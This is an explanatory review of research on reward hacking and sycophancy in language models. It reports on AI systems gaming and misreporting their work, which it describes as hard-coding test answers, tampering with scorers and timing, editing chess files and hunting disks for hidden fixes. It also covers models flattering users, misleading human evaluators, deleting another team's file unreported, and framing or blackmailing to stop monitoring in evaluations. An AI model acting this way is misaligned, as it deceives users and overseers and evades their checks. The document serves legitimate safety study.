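They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3 percent for √M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. Under either logarithmic formula, extra data brings diminishing returns. If gains were proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise them by only about 40 percent. These fits are for the height of the peak, so they support the rule for choosing K only indirectly.

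Both studies use a reward model in place of human raters and treat its score as the truth. Neither study can detect a fault that human raters share, because a proxy that learned the fault perfectly would appear to have no flaws.

### Longer answers

Length is the simplest such fault. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. To separate the effect of length from everything else, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bands (a token is a word or part of one) and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The rest of the total gain came from answers moving to longer bands. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length, which was set above the model's usual length.

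| Setting | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain due to length | Wins over starting model, learned reward | Wins over starting model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, human choices | 100 → 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, upvotes | 203 → 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue, synthetic choices | 59 → 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but they did not choose on length alone. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, these answers won only 48 percent of the time on open questions and 52 percent in dialogue, even though they were longer than the answers from the length-only training. That training had probably made the answers more detailed as well as longer. Some of the added length was therefore useful, but the learned reward contributed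 almost nothing beyond length.

No fix worked in all three settings. Tripling the KL penalty shortened answers to open questions to 120 tokens, but they lost to answers from standard training 55 percent of the time. A length penalty stopped training from making progress in two of the settings. Singhal and colleagues also balanced the comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. On open questions, this removed the reward model's preference for length, but the model then learned very little: its accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, where guessing would score 50.

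### Agreeing with the user

Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them, and the resulting behaviour in models is called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27 percent when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

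"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human preferences encourage models to agree with users. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

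"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction explained the error, the endorsement still scored higher 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts by a model prompted to be sycophantic.

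When assistants were optimised against that reward model, best-of-n sampling made them less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but reinforcement learning made them more likely to. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such behaviour should increase. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight, e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Agreement with a false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when the average weight is higher for answers that agree than for answers that don't. If 30 percent of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake, and the average weights are 2 for those answers and 1 for the others, the share after training is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46 percent. Comparing average rewards is enough to predict the direction of the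 change when optimisation is weak, but when it is strong, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if its average reward is lower.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. Among policies that meet this condition, it yields the one closest to the policy ordinary RLHF would produce. Developers need a way to detect agreement with a false belief, and the penalty does not reduce sycophancy already present in the starting model.

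In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. Because the update combined several changes, it is unclear from this episode how much harm the ratings alone caused.

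OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. The user trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users were pleased.

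Sycophancy doesn't come from reward models alone. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. Even models with no training as assistants shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. They mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but after assistant training every version dropped correct answers more readily. The released models gave up over half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had held most firmly. When the objection named a wrong alternative, trained versions switched to it in 61 to 100 percent of cases.

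The models already gave in this way after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced the behavior in the Tülu 3 family and increased it further in the OLMo 2 family. Part of what people call sycophancy is therefore imitation rather than reward hacking, and a penalty like Shapira and colleagues' would not remove that part. Yao and colleagues measured single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions, so their rates may not apply to models that reason before answering. Studies of this kind also count changed answers without asking users what they noticed. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found this gap across the field.

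### Persuading the rater

A long or flattering answer is easy to spot once someone looks for it, but a wrong answer that looks right is harder to catch, as with the robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

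RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 30 to 48 percent for programs. For the stories, it rose from 41 to 65 percent with a reward model built for the task, and from 47 to 70 percent with one trained on general chatbot preferences. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried but failed the full tests.

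In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. The reward models for the story task did not receive the stories, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The language model received only the opening of each story, which lacked the answer in about 87 percent of cases. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the reward. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

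Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because human evaluation in practice has the same limits. But their paper did not mention this choice, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it could not answer. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where the cuts were less severe. The experiment still supports the narrower finding that when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth, training makes the model more persuasive, and it misleads people who are short of time. It is poor evidence of how often this happens when the truth is available.

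### Ensembles, caps and training without a reward model

One remedy proposed in 2016 was to combine several proxies and use their average or lowest score. Thomas Coste and colleagues tried this for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), and found that cautious scoring by several reward models reduced reward hacking. Models trained separately tend to disagree about unfamiliar answers, so an answer that one model scores too highly often gets a low score from another. Ensembles don't help when all the models make the same mistake, which is why Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. For example, if every model learned from raters who favoured long answers, even the lowest score will be too high for long answers.

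In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Ted Moskovitz and colleagues combine several reward components and cap each one at the level beyond which a higher score no longer indicates better quality. The model then gains nothing by raising a component past its cap. Finding the right caps requires a better measure of quality than the reward itself, at least temporarily.

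Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay constant. Retraining addresses extrapolation because people judge the new kinds of answer, but it can't correct a preference for flattery that the same people have in every round.

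Some methods do without the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, rearranges the formula for the ideal policy so that the reward becomes λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Developers can then train the language model directly on people's choices by making this quantity larger for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues tested this method and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge.

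Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With a weak penalty, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. A correction for length changed the shape of the trade-off but did not prevent the decline. The smallest models got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the three methods. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

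## Coding and reasoning agents that cheat their tests

Coding is the main example of a task whose results a program can check without a human rater. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build such tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. The agent gets a description of the bug and the project's files from before the fix. Its reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old files and pass on the repaired ones. Because nobody has to read the agent's code, developers can run this training on a very large scale.

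Flattery doesn't work on a test suite, which removes the main cause of sycophancy. But tests try only a few inputs. Suppose an agent must write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and five tests check that it accepts 2, 7 and 13 and rejects 9 and 10. This function passes all five:

```
def is_prime(n):
    return n in (2, 7, 13)
```

The function is also useless, since it rejects 3, 5 and every other prime. The proxy reward is the share of tests passed, and the true reward is whether the function works. Now suppose one test wrongly requires the function to accept 9. A correct function fails that test, so only a function that cheats can pass them all. Several experiments below deliberately use faulty tests, because a pass then proves that the agent cheated.

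Hard-coding is possible because there are few tests. A coding agent can also act on the files around its answer. Its language model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model stops. If the agent can access the files that decide the reward, it can change them, as the evolved program repairer did when it deleted its check files. That program found the trick through random changes, whereas a language model has learned how testing software works from its training data.

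Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, measured the gap between proxy and true reward directly. They ran each program through an ordinary test runner, which the program could manipulate, and through a stricter checker that blocked three known tricks. They counted a program as a confirmed hack if it contained one of the tricks, passed the ordinary runner and failed the strict checker. They then trained four open models, rewarding them for passing the ordinary runner. When the prompt described the tricks, the pass rate on the ordinary runner rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks in the prompt delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. In a second version, some models also hard-coded answers, which the strict checker did not detect because it used the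 same inputs as the ordinary tests.

### Chess and METR's tasks in 2025

In early 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine none of them could beat, and gave them access to the computer running the game. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often edited the game's files instead of losing. This is specification gaming because the models had an instruction but no reward. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried editing the files only after a hint that normal play would not work.

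The instruction was to win, with no mention of fair play, so one can read the result as obedience to a loosely worded order. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* instead criticizes the design for forcing a conflict between honesty and winning, which means it can't show what models do when nothing pushes them either way. Both points limit what the experiment shows about motives, but they don't explain why some models cheated without a hint and others did not. The older models may simply have been worse at finding the trick.

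METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) offers better evidence because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed its tasks to measure ability and tried to make them hard to cheat. In one task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, its program looked up the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and tampered with the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly.

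o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in at least about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have prompted o3 to cheat and made cheating easier, but those tasks were also harder. The true rates are probably higher, since each of METR's two methods for finding suspicious runs missed cases that the other caught.

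Unlike the agent steering the boat in the lagoon, a language model can describe what its users want. After o3 had planned the cheat on the graphics task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user intended.

METR also changed the wording of one task and ran each version 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints some of the results. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs. When the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer had likely intended, it planned to cheat in 95 percent. The three-run difference doesn't show that the request backfired, but such a high rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that o3 had merely misunderstood. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research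 that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR conceded that the model could probably tell this scenario was contrived. o3 may have treated the tasks as a game in which odd solutions are welcome.

People who attempted the same tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. They also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which adapted both the chess game and one of METR's tasks, likewise found that o3 cheated far more than four other models, often after being told not to.

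A larger comparison suggests that training is partly responsible. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found specification gaming in models from all the frontier companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially, and so did letting a model reason for longer. Standard precautions at the time of use reduced specification gaming but did not eliminate it. The researchers had no access to the companies' training tasks, so they could not tell whether the models were repeating exploits that training had rewarded or whether this style of reasoning leads to exploits by itself.

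### Looking for answers that weren't there

Gui argues for the first explanation. When developers copy a public project and rewind it to an earlier date, the later fix sometimes remains in the copy. An agent that finds it during training gets full reward for very little work. To test agents without access to the fix, Gui removed the later history, cut off the network and allowed the agents only to read files and propose a solution. Eight models attempted each of 20 tasks three times. The tasks came from three large projects, including the Linux kernel.

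Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt stalled. The models started with the project's recorded history, then searched leftover data that ordinary work never touches, and finally the whole disk. One model inferred from the set-up that it was probably in a benchmark and that the real fix might still be stored nearby. Another recalled that the project's programmers had already fixed the bug, tried to download their version, and wrote its own fix only after every attempt failed.

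No model searched on two of the 20 tasks, which were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a single label to a file format. More models tended to search on harder tasks. Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts, so a task that models always fail would score low. The result therefore concerns tasks that models solve only some of the time, where a shortcut makes the most difference.

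Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately as a baseline, searched on only one task, where looking through the installed software was reasonable. Gui took this as evidence that Anthropic had fixed a fault that users had reported in earlier Claude models. The study did not include OpenAI's models. Its definition of cheating is also open to dispute, because an engineer who suspects that someone has already fixed a bug would normally look for the fix. Gui therefore gave searches of the recorded history the lowest severity. Sweeping the disk for hidden tests is harder to defend. Leaky training would explain these searches well, but this is still an inference, since Gui did not have the models' training records either.

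### Rates at the end of 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched the widest comparison so far, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest rate of the 20. Because rates differ this much within one company, cheating can't be an unavoidable result of training models on checkable tasks.

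*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The definition covers more than passing a test dishonestly, so the cheating rates can't be compared with METR's. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the judgements.

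How often a model cheats also depends on what other agents around it do, so a ranking of models from one setting may not hold in another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52 to 85 percent of its programs, and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1 percent.

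### Does learning to cheat change other behaviour?

Training that rewards cheating may also strengthen other bad behaviour. This is a larger worry than a hard-coded test answer, which does limited damage and which users often notice. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this concern in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of increasingly serious exploits, from flattering a user's politics to altering a checklist, and then gave it a chance to edit the code that set its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, without having been trained to. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless cheating. The models then cheated in new ways, and sometimes behaved badly in ways unrelated to cheating.

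Jan Betley and colleagues named that second effect emergent misalignment in 2025, after they trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user and it began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations. Anthropic reported the same year that models which learned to cheat in its coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Outsiders had no access to those models or environments, so two groups rebuilt the experiment with open models.

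In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute used reinforcement learning to train four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems whose checker had three known weaknesses. In one version, the prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to use them. In another, the researchers left the weaknesses out of the prompt but first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described them. All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most training settings. In the second, the two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

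Misalignment was much less consistent. The researchers averaged six evaluations and changed the grading so that only clear ill intent, such as deliberate harm or a bid for power, counted as misaligned. In the evaluation with the highest rates, the model assists a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its use of AI if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can then frame someone. Another evaluation gives the model a chance to stop a new monitoring system by blackmail. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses for the four runs that learned to cheat from the articles:

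| Run | Average of six evaluations | Framing a colleague | Blackmail over monitoring | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8 | 65 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0 | 39 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3 | 25 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7 | 15 | 15 | 2.7 |

In the first row, the framing evaluation accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. Part of the rest may not come from cheating, since the smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misalignment even when the researchers trained it on a checker without the weaknesses. Training on the articles also raised misalignment in two of the four models before they had learned to cheat. But these models may be hard to misalign by any method. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment on Olmo 32B, its average rose by only about 4 points.

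In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect, so that a model could pass them only by cheating, and described the available cheats in the prompt. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training, and its misalignment scores rose as it learned to do so. The scores did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

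The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jose and Stastny's score averages ten measures, eight of which come from conversations where one model acts out difficult situations with the trained model and another model grades the exchange. Some of those eight cover mild faults, such as doing something "disappointing or unwanted", which would not have counted under the AI Security Institute's stricter grading. The faulty tests also matter, because they left the model no honest way to earn the reward. Both results show that learning to cheat can cause some wider misalignment in open models, but the amount found depends on the model and on what researchers count as misalignment.

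### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

The disagreement is sharper over a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add a line to the prompt saying that cheating is acceptable there. In one such line, Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so rewarding it need not strengthen rule-breaking traits. The model still learns to cheat, often faster, but the prompt is meant to keep this from affecting its other behaviour.

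Inoculation prompting worked in Jose and Stastny's experiment. Models trained with the extra line cheated just as much, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different lines and saw no measurable benefit. The highest rates of framing and blackmail came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because they made only one run for each line. They also used a training setting that they later suspected of producing less misalignment, which would leave less for the prompts to prevent.

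Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, which would help if a developer did not control its later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. Yet when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had seen neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs against their 0.25 to 0.36. Its stated opinions were therefore a misleading guide to how learning to cheat would affect it. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associated cheating with bad character from its original training, and that the documents strengthened the association.

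Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, object that inoculation may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question used a certain format. Without inoculation, it gave his name as its own 31 percent of the time. After training with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions almost never did so with an empty system prompt. When the researchers put the line back, the rate was close to 100 percent. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought out the persona.

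Other fixes had the same weakness. Mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the insecure code training data made GPT-4o look safe on standard questions, with under 0.4 percent of its answers misaligned. But when insecure code made up a fifth of the data and the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 22.3 percent were misaligned. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked much better. With the same format, 0.41 percent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format.

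These experiments trained models on fixed examples, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to this by inoculating GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself. Harmless and opposite prompts then no longer triggered misalignment, and the original inoculation line triggered it in 11.6 percent of answers, down from 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. But Qwen3-32B, another model they tried, did not benefit from training on its own answers. The objection is therefore weaker for the kind of training that produces coding agents, though it still applies. In one respect it matters more for these agents, because nearly everything they do contains cues that recall their training, such as code, files and failing tests.
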